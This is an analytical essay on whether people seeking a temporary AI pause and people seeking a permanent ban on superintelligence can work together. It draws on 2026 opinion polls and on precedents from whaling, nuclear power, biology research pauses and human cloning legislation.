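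Politico's poll that month, by the research firm Public First, gave people a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% of 2,064 American adults chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% did not know. Trump's voters were split 44% to 40%. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, support for a pause was between 45% and 51% across the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax, writing in Ukrainian, paraphrases the pause option as the view that AI is already advanced enough and that further improvement needs a pause. Both someone who wants a five-year break and someone happy to keep the AI of 2026 forever could choose that option.

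A year earlier, 64% of FLI's respondents had supported an "immediate pause" until AI was proven safe, but they were rating that policy by itself, while Public First's respondents had to weigh a pause against the benefits of continuing. The different question probably explains Public First's lower figure better than a change in opinion does, since other polls show Americans becoming more negative about AI over that period.

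Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling firm, found much higher support in September 2026 when it asked about both camps' demands at once. Common Dreams reports that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported Sanders's bill, which combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, and 25% opposed it. Even among Republicans, 63% were in favour. Some respondents may have wanted the pause and accepted the permanent ban along with it, so the result may overstate support for the ban alone. Common Dreams also describes the bill as banning programs that can both surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. On that description, a superintelligence that people could reliably switch off might be legal, and a slowdown advocate could support the permanent ban without giving up much.

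Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters on the subject again in late September 2026. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Both camps can claim the 58% because the reported result does not distinguish temporary from permanent opposition. People who object to companies building it but would trust a public laboratory could also claim this figure.

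Journalists can also lose the distinction between delaying superintelligence and preventing it permanently when they report a poll. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* covers an older survey that asked whether regulation should aim at "delaying" superintelligence. In that survey, 63% agreed that regulation should actively prevent it, but the headline described them as wanting to prevent it from "ever being achieved".

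### How firm the opinions are

FLI campaigns for a prohibition, and its survey found majority support for one. The AI Policy Institute wrote its own questionnaire, found majority support for mandatory safety standards and called the report *The AI Safety Majority*. Either sponsor could get a result it liked without falsifying anything, simply by choosing the answer options. The AI Policy Institute recruits from online panels that people join voluntarily. In 2023 it had YouGov repeat some of its questions and got similar answers, which gives some reassurance about the sample but doesn't test the choice of questions. FLI encouraged independent researchers to run more surveys of this kind.

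Independent pollsters have confirmed the general unease. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, which is run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In that survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Earlier that year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) reports an October 2026 ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 57% called AI bad for society, but only 17% called it extremely bad. These results are consistent with a large majority for slowing or regulating AI. They don't measure how many people oppose AI permanently, though the 17% may be the most likely to join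 that camp.

Many of these opinions are loosely held. In FLI's survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% must have supported both, although the two policies conflict. Respondents who scored low on a test of what AI can already do ranked a pause among their three favourite policies, yet 39% of them also supported unrestricted development. Better-informed respondents were more sceptical of superhuman AI: 72% of high scorers were not bought in to it, compared with 49% of low scorers. Bryson Gillette profiles the 64% as one group, so its report does not show whether the better informed lean towards "never" or "not yet".

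People also worry more about hacking and job losses than about superintelligence. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, while 33% saw a high risk of it causing human extinction. Only about half of FLI's respondents had thought about the long-term impacts of AI with any frequency. The London march drew only a tiny fraction of the people who would tell a pollster they want a pause.

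It is also unclear how many people would base their vote on AI. Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns for strong AI rules, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. According to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*, roughly three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by AI companies' political committees. But that answer is easy to give when the respondent knows nothing else about the candidate. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, so a voter worried about AI might not know which party to choose.

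Opinion has also changed quickly. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Gallup found that Americans' attitudes towards AI improved for two years, then worsened in 2026. A few popular medical discoveries might improve opinion again just as quickly.

Proof that superintelligence was safe might not win over everyone who now says "not yet". *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a Blue Rose Research survey of about 2,000 Americans, which found that they do not see Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia as desirable. FLI's respondents had seemed more enthusiastic, with 66% calling abundance and an end to scarcity a good reason to develop superhuman AI. But people can like abundance and still dislike a future in which nearly everybody is permanently unemployable,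 which is what an Anthropic researcher quoted by Teslo expects. Some of the people who say "not yet" may turn out to share that objection.

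## How a temporary ban can become permanent

Permanent opponents of AI can keep a conditional ban in force after its condition has been met, even if they are a minority. Suppose a mixed coalition wins a ban that governments promise to reconsider once researchers solve some problem. Years later, the researchers solve it, or nearly do. Slowdown advocates are willing to lift the ban, but lifting it takes a vote, and the permanent opponents vote no. If the rules require a large majority for any change, a fairly small group of opponents can keep the ban in place.

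Commercial whaling is probably the best-documented example. Governments suspended it from the 1985/86 season and promised to review the decision by 1990, but the suspension is still in force.

### How the whaling ban passed

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) started as a group of whaling nations. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018) explains that the IWC's 1946 founding treaty aims to conserve whales and so allow the "orderly development of the whaling industry", and that changing the IWC's binding rules requires a three-quarters majority. Any country may join, even if it has never hunted whales.

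In 1972 the United States proposed a ten-year halt to commercial whaling at the International Whaling Commission (IWC), but the motion lost by six votes to four, with four abstentions, according to New Zealand Press Association's *Whaling to continue*. By 1979 the IWC had 23 members, and *Thirty-First Annual Meeting of the International Whaling Commission, 1979* (1980) counts only ten that still whaled commercially. Non-whaling countries kept joining, and they made the later majorities possible, according to Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission*. In 1981 a ban won by 16 votes to eight, which was still too few for it to pass (Reuters, 1981). A ban passed on 23 July 1982 by 25 votes to seven (Reuters, 1982).

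The 25 countries that voted for the moratorium did not all want the same thing. *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) collects what delegates told the International Whaling Commission (IWC) before and during the vote. Britain's delegation said in 1981 that it had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". It might consider lifting the ban if somebody showed beyond reasonable doubt that whaling could resume safely, and if satisfactory ways of killing whales were available. Sweden had offered to discuss reopening whaling once the science was better, and Spain called the measure a temporary interruption. Joji Morishita, a Japanese fisheries official who later chaired the IWC, picked quotations that help Japan's case, but he also writes that other governments and campaign groups were arguing for a permanent prohibition in 1982. The IWC's *Statement issued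 at the conclusion of the special Commissioners' meeting* (2002) likewise lists both scientific uncertainty and "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling" among the reasons for the vote.

The new rule set commercial catch limits at zero for the 1985/86 season "and thereafter". It required the IWC to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest and "consider modification of this provision". But it did not oblige the IWC to make a change, and it set no condition for ending the ban, such as a whale population at which hunting would resume. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* (1982), the circular sent to governments that August, includes the words "until the Commission decides otherwise", which are missing from the text Morishita quotes. With or without those words, the limits would stay at zero until three-quarters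 of the voting members agreed to change them.

That gave a minority the power to keep the ban in place. Thirty-two countries voted yes or no in 1982, so the ban needed 24 votes to pass. If the same 32 had later voted on whether to lift it, lifting it would also have needed 24 votes, so nine countries could have blocked it. Even if 16 of the 25 supporters had sincerely wanted a temporary pause, the other nine could have kept the ban permanently.

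If the zero limits had been set to expire in 1990 unless three-quarters of the members renewed them, nine countries could have ended the ban by blocking renewal, and seven had opposed it from the start. The rule for what happened when members disagreed therefore probably mattered more than the delegates' assurances about their intentions.

### The scientists' answer

The IWC's Scientific Committee spent more than eight years developing a method for setting catches, to replace one that had needed better data than anybody had. The new method, the Revised Management Procedure, accounted for bad population estimates, false catch records and environmental disasters. It forbade all hunting of a population that had fallen below 54% of its natural size and set quotas that would let populations climb above 70%, according to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*. Doug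 Butterworth, a fisheries scientist on the committee, thought almost every fishery in the world would have to close under the same standard. Some stocks of minke whales, a small and plentiful species, still met that standard.

The IWC's scientific committee unanimously recommended the procedure in 1992, and the IWC accepted a draft. A year later in Kyoto, governments declined to adopt the final version, even though the remaining technical work was done. Philip Hammond, the British biologist who chaired the committee, resigned that month. He wrote that the reasons "were nothing to do with science", and that some governments had quoted his committee's report out of context to make those reasons look scientific. He asked what the point of a scientific committee was if governments treated its unanimous advice with contempt.

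Hammond told The Independent that adopting the procedure would not have committed anyone to lifting the ban. Governments still had to discuss whether whalers could kill whales humanely and who would monitor the fleets. This makes the refusal harder to defend, because a government that only wanted safe catches would have lost nothing by approving the procedure. In a reply published in The Independent as *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a reader asked whether Hammond expected a minority of nations intent on whaling to dominate the commission. The reader added that nobody outside the committee had yet confirmed the results of its computer simulations.

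Governments adopted the procedure in 1994, and Animal People's *Whales for missiles* (1994) suggested that commercial whaling might be less than a year from reopening. But at the same meeting, governments also created a sanctuary around Antarctica, where commercial whaling is forbidden "irrespective of the conservation status" of the whales. The countries that voted for this rule knew that no finding about whale numbers could end the ban there.

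### The talks on inspection

Governments had also agreed to set up an inspection scheme before lifting the ban, so that whalers could not exceed their quotas. Negotiators had to settle how many international observers would sail with the fleets, how to track the ships, how quickly crews would report each kill, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale, how to trace meat on sale, and who would pay. Morishita counts more than forty meetings in over ten years. The talks broke down in 2005, and by 2007 the IWC acknowledged that it had reached an impasse.

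Each side blamed the other. Opponents of whaling said that the whaling countries had resisted international observers and refused to bear the costs. Morishita claims that whenever the whaling countries accepted one condition, their opponents proposed a new one, and he concludes that the opponents did not want the negotiations to finish.

The whaling countries had been recruiting too. The Independent's *Japan buys votes to take control of whaling body* describes a ten-year campaign in which Japan used foreign aid to persuade small countries, some of them landlocked, to join and vote on its side. In 2006 that side passed, by one vote, a declaration that the moratorium was "no longer necessary", but it had no legal effect because changing the catch limits still took a three-quarters majority. A proposed compromise in 2010, which would have formally kept the ban while allowing smaller hunts under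 IWC control, also failed. Morishita blames campaign groups that raised money from the conflict. But Pew Charitable Trusts, a conservation group that had wanted an agreement, blames Japan in *International Whaling Commission Fails to Find a Way Forward for Whales* (2010) for not agreeing to phase out its Antarctic whaling.

In September 2018 Japan proposed that the International Whaling Commission (IWC) reopen commercial whaling for stocks that its Scientific Committee judged healthy. The proposal needed 51 votes and got 27, with 41 against. The day before, 40 countries had voted for *Resolution 2018-5* (2018), which reaffirms the moratorium and tasks the IWC with restoring whale populations to their "pre-industrial levels". The Scientific Committee's procedure would allow hunting of stocks well below that level, so by then the majority had a stricter goal than the one the scientists had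 worked towards.

Japan left the International Whaling Commission (IWC) on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. The Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020) blames members with "zero tolerance to whaling". The Iruka & Kujira Action Network (2018), a Japanese conservation group, suspected that the government mainly wanted to escape the cost of its Antarctic fleet.

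### Was it right to keep the ban?

The best argument for keeping the ban is that whalers had cheated. People killed an estimated 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, and the Animal Welfare Institute (2018) thinks the true depletion is worse than the records suggest because of illegal and unreported whaling. From late 1993, Russian scientists began to reveal that Soviet fleets had concealed the killing of more than 100,000 whales. A quota that looks safe in a computer simulation can't protect whales if the catch reports are false, so the demand for observers was reasonable, even if some governments also found it convenient. Japan weakened the case for lifting the ban by continuing to hunt whales under an exemption for research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's scientific aims did not justify the number of whales it took.

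Values had changed as well. In 1981 Britain had talked about when whaling might resume, but the UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission* later declared that Britain opposed all whaling except limited hunting by aboriginal communities. In the Animal Welfare Institute's *IWC67 in Florianopolis, Brazil* (2018), campaigners oppose whaling because it is cruel and because whales play a role in marine ecosystems. British voters may change their minds about cruelty, and it would be odd if a delegate's remark in 1981 bound them for ever. Under the rule, governments had promised only to consider reopening whaling.

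Still, Japan and the scientists had reason to feel deceived. They had worked for years on a question whose answer turned out not to matter to many of the governments that had asked it. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019), a history of the dispute, claims that the environmental movement "hijacked" the IWC, which then paid little regard to more sophisticated science. That probably describes the 1993 meeting fairly. It doesn't show that the British delegation was lying in 1981, because a government can make a promise sincerely and then be replaced by one that doesn't share the commitment. But an ally who sincerely supports a temporary ban and later changes her mind makes it as hard to lift as one who lied from the start.

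### California's wait for a waste dump

California's ban on new nuclear plants has lasted fifty years because nobody has met the condition for lifting it. Legislators passed the ban in June 1976, days before a public vote on a harsher measure that would also have restricted existing plants. Voters rejected that measure by about two to one.

California's Nuclear Safeguards Act bars the state's Energy Commission from licensing a new reactor until the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level radioactive waste. A companion section sets a similar condition about reprocessing used fuel. The electricity company PG&E, which had hoped to build ten nuclear plants along the coast, fought the law up to the Supreme Court and lost in 1983. Half a dozen bills to get around the law have failed in the past twenty years, according to the Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear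 Safeguards Act* (2026).

Meeting the condition depends on federal officials, whom California does not control. A power company can design a safer reactor, but it can't open a national waste repository, and Congress has still not settled on a permanent solution. E&E News' *California Dems push Congress on nuclear waste* (2026) reports that two members of Congress from California complained in June 2026 that their colleagues were avoiding the subject.

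If a repository did open, the ban could end more easily than the whaling ban can. The Energy Commission would report that the condition was met, and after a waiting period it could license plants unless a house of the Legislature voted to disapprove. Opponents of nuclear power would therefore need a majority to keep the ban, rather than the quarter of votes that can keep the whaling ban. They would still have other arguments, since groups that defended the law in 2026 also cited cost, security and weaker federal safety rules, according to Davis Vanguard (2026). But existing law still declares a state policy of encouraging nuclear energy wherever feasible, according to California Assembly staff.

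The Legislature might not wait for a repository. Assembly member Lisa Calderon introduced a bill in 2026 to exempt advanced reactors from the ban, then reduced it to a study days before a hostile committee hearing in April. Campaigners celebrated its defeat. But Penn (2026) reports in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* that the Legislature passed a bill in August to study partially lifting the ban. He found that lawmakers now worry much less about used fuel than about having enough clean electricity.

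Wisconsin dropped a similar ban in 2016, Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022, and Illinois began lifting its ban in 2023, starting with small reactors. New Jersey followed in 2026 by replacing its old waste standard with a requirement for modern storage. Its legislators called the old standard "an obsolete and artificial barrier", and energy prices there had risen nearly 78% since 2016, according to Fox 5 New York's *NJ lifts 50-year block on new nuclear power plants*. Ordinary majorities in these states wanted the electricity, so they rewrote or abolished the condition instead of waiting for a permanent federal repository.

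### Two pauses in biology that ended

The pause on recombinant DNA was short, and the people who asked for it wanted to do the research. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues urged scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics might escape from a laboratory. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with physical and biological barriers matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

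There were few permanent opponents at Asilomar, and critics objected that the scientists there were judging their own field. Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon let outsiders judge the research. In the summer of 1976, its city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and handed the question to a board of local residents. After months of hearings, the residents recommended letting the work proceed with some extra precautions, and the council agreed early in 1977. So a pause can end even when a panel of ordinary people reviews it, at least when the panel has time to hear the evidence and a specific proposal to judge.

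The second pause was on gain-of-function research, here meaning experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The US government stopped funding such work in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and smallpox in federal laboratories. Many of the scientists who had called for limits wanted the risks properly assessed first and did not object to virology itself. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it published a procedure for reviewing proposed experiments. Nobody had proved the experiments safe, but ending the pause in effect required only a new policy, which the officials who had imposed the pause could write themselves.

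In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy. If officials can end a pause by finishing a document, the pause will fairly reliably end, but the danger may remain much the same.

| | Main supporters | Who could end it | If nobody acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial whaling | Governments wanting a pause and governments wanting a permanent ban, with conservation groups | Three-quarters of IWC members voting | Ban continued | In force since the 1985/86 season |
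| New reactors in California | Opponents of nuclear power, and legislators seeking a milder law | Energy Commission after federal approval, or the Legislature | Ban continued | In force since 1976 |
| Recombinant DNA | Researchers in the field | The researchers, then NIH | Scientists were free to resume, since the pause was voluntary | Ended by 1976 |
| Gain-of-function funding | Worried scientists and federal officials | Federal officials | Pause continued | Ended in 2017; new halt in 2025 |

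Four cases aren't enough to separate these causes. The bans with many permanent opponents were also the ones that needed help from a foreign government or Congress, and the biology pauses were much narrower. But the gain-of-function pause, like the whaling ban, would have continued if officials had done nothing, and it ended anyway. A default that keeps a ban in place seems to matter most when the people who could change it don't want to or can't agree.

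### How far the comparison carries to AI

Whaling was a weak industry by the time it was banned. Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026) points out that it was declining by the 1970s because whalers had killed so many whales, and that some fleets had stopped before the ban. Few people outside Japan, Norway and Iceland missed whaling. A ban on superintelligence would disappoint armies, patients hoping for new medicines, and the richest companies in the world and their investors. They would press governments to lift it, with much more money and public sympathy than the whalers had.

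For this reason the states that repealed their nuclear bans may be a better guide to AI than the IWC. When electricity became expensive, legislators dropped the waste condition even though nobody had met it. Governments could do the same with a safety test for superintelligence, and slowdown advocates would then face the opposite danger, a ban that ends too early. Permanent opponents would be useful allies in that case, because they would keep defending the ban after voters and politicians had grown impatient. Whether a slowdown advocate should want them in the coalition depends partly on whether she thinks a ban is more likely to become permanent or to end too early.

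Commercial pressure also affects which bans pass. Companies that strong could probably defeat a ban in ordinary times, so one that passed might well follow a disaster. Voters would then be frightened and angry, and more of them than today might want superintelligence never built. PG&E was a powerful company too, and it has been on the losing side in California for fifty years. The AI industry's strength makes a permanent ban less likely overall, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen to a ban that had already passed despite the industry's opposition.

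The voting rule would matter here as it did in 1982. If a body's members were split like the respondents to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, the 30% who said "never" could keep a ban in place alone under the IWC's rules. In the US Senate, where 41 of the 100 members can usually block a bill, they would need eleven more votes. Under a simple majority rule, they would need to persuade about three in ten of the other members. The public buy-in condition in the institute's Statement on Superintelligence could give them another way to keep the ban.

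The scientific half of the test would be harder for AI than for whales. Biologists could count whales during the ban, and each year gave them more whales and better data. Researchers can study weaker AI systems during a ban, but they can't observe a superintelligence without building one. If someone demanded another year of evidence, it would be very difficult to tell whether they were stalling, as Morishita suspected his opponents of doing, or were right that the evidence was thin.

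A country can also leave a treaty. When Japan left the IWC, it gave up its Antarctic hunt and promised to keep setting its catches by the Revised Management Procedure, so the scientists' work still protected whales. Similarly, if researchers had found a safe way to build superintelligence, a country that left an AI treaty out of frustration might use their method. But a country that left before then, because it expected the others never to lift the ban, would have no safe method to use. Its departure alone could defeat the treaty's purpose, which no single whaling country could do.

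## When allies who want a total ban refuse a partial one

Permanent opponents of AI can also stop a ban from starting. If they vote against a limited ban because it is too weak, it may fail in a legislature that would otherwise have passed it. The total ban they want may not have the votes either, which would leave no restriction at all.

Suppose a legislature is choosing between no rule, a partial ban and a total ban, and needs 60 of 100 votes to pass anything. Fifty members want the partial ban, forty want the total ban and ten want no rule. The partial ban can pass only if at least ten of the forty who want a total ban vote for it.

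Whether they will depends on how much they value the partial ban and on what they think it would do to their chances of a total ban later. Say that no rule is worth 0 to them, a total ban 1 and a partial ban *v*. Let *h* be the chance that they eventually get a total ban if they hold out, and *a* the chance if they accept the partial ban first. Holding out is worth *h*, and accepting is worth *a* + (1 − *a*)*v*, so they should accept when

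*v* > (*h* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

Suppose these allies value a total ban at 1, no rule at 0 and a partial ban at *v*, and *a* is the chance of still winning a total ban after accepting a partial one. With invented values of 0.3 for *v* and 0.1 for *a*, accepting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. They should refuse if they think holding out has a 50% chance of winning the total ban, and accept if they think it has a 20% chance. If they consider the partial ban worse than no rule, *v* is negative, and they should accept only if doing so makes a total ban more likely. Accepting could make one more likely by giving the public a first law to build on, or less likely if voters lose interest once legislators have dealt with the most alarming case. The formula leaves out delay and the chance of refusing now and getting the partial ban later, which makes refusing more attractive.

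### Cloning in Congress

To clone a human embryo, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg cell with the nucleus of a body cell. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would then transfer the embryo to a womb, where it might grow into a child with the same genes as the donor of the body cell. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, the scientist takes stem cells from the embryo after a few days, which destroys the embryo. Researchers hoped to use these cells to study genetic diseases and to grow tissue that a patient's body would not reject.

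In a Gallup poll cited in NRL News' *U.S. Senate Braces for Historic Votes on Human Cloning* (2002), Americans opposed cloning to produce a child by 90% to 8%, but disapproved of cloning embryos for medical research by a smaller margin, 61% to 34%.

NIH's *Cloning* counts seven bills in Congress in 2001 and 2002 that would have banned only reproductive cloning and five that would have banned both kinds. On 31 July 2001 the House rejected a partial ban by 249 votes to 178, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 107th Congress > House > Vote 300*, and then passed a total ban by 265 to 162. So at least 16 members voted for the total ban without having voted against the partial one. Some of them may have wanted whichever ban they could get.

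A simple majority was enough in the House, but in the Senate a controversial bill usually needs 60 votes. Senators were roughly evenly divided, with about a dozen undecided, according to California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans ‘Appear Dead’ in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon*. President Bush supported the total ban, sponsored by Sam Brownback of Kansas and Mary Landrieu of Louisiana. The main rival bill, from Arlen Specter and Dianne Feinstein, would have let scientists clone embryos but not implant them. Bush's health secretary, Tommy Thompson, said he would recommend a veto of any such bill, so it might have failed even with 60 votes.

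Negotiations collapsed on 12 June 2002, when Brownback rejected the majority leader's offer to consider cloning legislation without amendments. Brownback said in Baptist Press that the leaders had promised a debate and a vote in February or March, but then broke the promise by trying to rush a vote in June with no floor debate. The immediate dispute was therefore about procedure. But Brownback was evidently also unwilling to narrow the ban, though he would accept a shorter one. He had tried to pass a six-month moratorium on all cloning in late 2001, and BioWorld reports that he later floated a two-year one.

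The House passed a total ban again in February 2003, by 241 to 155. It first defeated another partial ban, which would have expired after ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). The total ban stalled in the Senate again.

### Why they refused

The National Right to Life Committee, the anti-abortion group that publishes NRL News, told senators in June 2002 that it regarded the Specter-Feinstein bill "as far worse than no legislation at all", so its *v* in the formula was negative. It warned senators that it would count any vote for the bill against them, even a vote to end debate.

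The group believed that a cloned embryo was a human being, so it couldn't treat a partial ban as half of what it wanted. In its view, a law that let scientists make cloned embryos but banned implanting them would have federal agents making sure that none survived. When Specter considered adding a twelve-day limit on the embryos' growth, the group's Douglas Johnson replied that the bill "would make it a crime not to kill".

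The total-ban side also argued that a partial ban would not work. NRL News cites testimony in which the Justice Department warned that cloned embryos would probably look just like the embryos that fertility clinics transfer thousands of times a year. An inspector could watch an illegal transfer without knowing it. The department thought a ban on making cloned embryos would be easier to enforce, because the work takes visible steps and sophisticated equipment. Someone who cared only about preventing cloned children could accept this argument, since it doesn't depend on any view about embryos.

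Supporters of research cloning replied that inspectors could register and track every cloned embryo, and that nobody could claim credit for a cloned child without risking prosecution. The second argument seems right about scientists who want fame, but less so about a private client who wants a child and no publicity.

The opponents of research cloning also had some reason to think they could win a total ban. The House and the president supported them, and so did the public, if the Gallup figures are right. When *h* is high, refusing a partial ban is reasonable even for people who see some value in it.

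Supporters of research cloning also refused to compromise. They could have banned the cloning of children by accepting the total ban, but they preferred no law because they thought a total ban would curtail medical research and keep Americans from treatments developed abroad. Each side preferred no law to the other's bill, and neither had 60 votes. That was enough to produce a deadlock, even though nearly all the senators involved wanted to ban reproductive cloning.

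### Ten votes for a moratorium

President Bush had appointed a council of scientists, doctors, lawyers and philosophers, and it took up cloning first. The President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) records that all 17 members who stated a position wanted to ban cloning to produce children. Seven of them would have permitted research cloning with regulation, three preferred a moratorium on it and seven wanted to ban it. CBS News' *Bush Advisers Reject Cloning Ban* reports that an eighteenth member had missed most of the meetings and took no position.

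The Council then voted on two packages, both of which banned cloning to produce children. Ten members supported a four-year moratorium on research cloning, and seven supported regulated research. Judging by the numbers, the ten were the seven who wanted a permanent ban and the three who wanted a pause. Michael Sandel, a philosopher in the minority, pointed out that most of the Council had rejected a permanent ban, since the three who wanted a pause and the seven who supported regulated research also made ten.

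Members who wanted a permanent ban said so openly in their personal statements. The columnist Charles Krauthammer opposed all cloning but saw no consensus for banning it in research. He argued that no ban is permanent in a democracy anyway, and that a moratorium differs from a ban in that its supporters, rather than its opponents, have to make their case when legislators return to the subject. He was confident that he could make that case again.

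The theologian Gilbert Meilaender noted that a moratorium would give him four years of the policy he thought best. He hoped that further debate and other kinds of research would persuade people to continue it indefinitely, and he declined to treat the pause as time for writing regulations. The lawyer Rebecca Dresser voted for the same moratorium because she wanted scientists to gather evidence that they needed cloned embryos, and she could imagine studies that would justify making them.

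Elizabeth Blackburn, a biologist in the minority, objected that scientists could get the information only from the research the moratorium would stop. She also feared that if a moratorium lasted until the government had built an elaborate new regulatory system, the system might never appear, and opponents would get the "de facto ban" they could not get through legislation.

Her first objection applies fairly well to what the majority proposed. Research on animals and on spare embryos from fertility clinics could answer some questions, but it couldn't show how cloned human cells compare with the alternatives. Her second objection applies less well, because the President's Council on Bioethics specified that the moratorium should lapse after four years unless Congress took further action. Opponents of research would have had to win a new vote to extend it, whereas under the rules of the whaling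 ban they would only have had to block a vote to lift it.

The ten members had found terms that supporters of a permanent ban and supporters of a pause could both accept, but Congress did not adopt them. Christianity Today's *Cloning* (2002) reports that Bush's White House cited the majority's recommendation but still urged the Senate to "take action this year to ban all human cloning". The moratorium also offered nothing to the senators who wanted the research to start, about half the Senate.

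### The same dispute at the United Nations

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, after the Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori announced that he meant to clone a baby. According to Mantell, they wanted governments to ban reproductive cloning first, which nearly all governments opposed, and then address research cloning. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005* explains that they kept the proposal narrow because they did not expect a ban on both to get the near-consensus that a United Nations treaty requires.

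More than 30 countries, led by the United States, Spain and the Philippines, refused to start with a ban on reproductive cloning alone. American diplomats gave the same two reasons as campaigners at home. They said such a ban would be hard to enforce where laboratories could clone embryos for research. And one delegate called the production of embryos for immediate destruction "an equal affront to human life and dignity", according to C-Fam's *Franco-German Partial-Cloning Ban Faces Broad Opposition at UN*, an account from campaigners for the total ban. In November 2002, with no general agreement in sight on either approach, the General Assembly's legal committee postponed the debate until the following September.

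By autumn 2003 there were two rival drafts. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists 45 sponsors, including Costa Rica and the United States, for the draft that covered all cloning, and 14, including Belgium, Britain, China and Japan, for the narrower one. On 6 November, Iran moved on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference to adjourn the debate until 2005. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions.

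France, Germany, Belgium and Britain voted for the delay, and the United States and Costa Rica voted against it. So supporters of the partial ban helped stop the talks that year, presumably because they expected to lose a vote on the drafts. The total-ban side had refused to agree to the narrow treaty first, but both sides preferred no treaty to their opponents' draft.

Governments returned to the subject in October 2004, a year early. Susan Moore, speaking for the United States, again called a partial ban "unacceptable", according to The Scientist's *UN delays cloning vote*. A month later diplomats gave up on a treaty and agreed to draft a nonbinding declaration, although the Associated Press reported that nearly all 191 UN members supported banning reproductive cloning.

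The legal committee approved the declaration in February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. The General Assembly adopted it on 8 March by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Germany voted for it and France voted against. According to the United Nations, the declaration asks governments to outlaw all human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government that permits research cloning can read this as covering only cloning that conflicts with those principles, and decide that the work in its own laboratories does not.

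The total-ban side won the vote, but the result placed no legal obligation on anyone. Some of its members still counted the collapse of the narrow treaty as a success. C-Fam's *UN to Reach Final Decision on Human Cloning* said in 2004 that France and Germany had failed to win the world's "stamp of approval" for experimental cloning. That was a gain for people who thought the narrow treaty worse than none, but anyone who had joined them mainly to prevent the cloning of children was left without a treaty.

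### Partial laws on AI

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 regulate companies that develop frontier models, but they do not forbid superintelligence. There is no well-known case of a group opposed to AI altogether trying to defeat one of these laws for being too weak. This is only weak evidence that such groups support the laws, because a small organisation could ignore or oppose a state bill without anybody reporting it. Its refusal would also have mattered little, since groups like Stop AI have far less political support than the opponents of research cloning, who included half of the Senate.

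Permanent opponents also have less reason to oppose these laws than the National Right to Life Committee had to oppose the Specter-Feinstein bill. A rule that makes companies disclose their safety plans does not require anyone to do what Stop AI considers wrong. Stop AI might complain that the rule makes the industry look supervised, which would lower *v* but perhaps not below zero. And because most voters prefer safety standards to a ban when pollsters offer both, a group that holds out for a total ban can't expect to get one soon.

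PauseAI's proposal seems more likely to cause trouble, because its agency would approve some large training runs that Stop AI believes could kill everyone. Stop AI could reasonably consider such an agency worse than none. It could also borrow the Justice Department's argument. Inspectors might be unable to tell a training run that will produce a superintelligence from one that will produce a useful assistant, so a ban on all large runs would be easier to enforce.

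The examples of Brownback and the Council's majority suggest that people who want a total ban will accept a temporary ban more readily than a narrow one. Permanent opponents of AI might therefore support a broad pause with an end date when they would not support a lasting but narrow law. Sanders's bill partly resembles the Council's proposal, in that it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development.

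The deadlock over cloning probably did little harm to people who only wanted to prevent cloned children. Nobody is known to have produced one since, and most scientists did not want to try. AI companies, by contrast, are spending heavily to build more powerful systems, so slowdown advocates would lose much more from a few years of deadlock.

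## Hidden aims and honesty between allies

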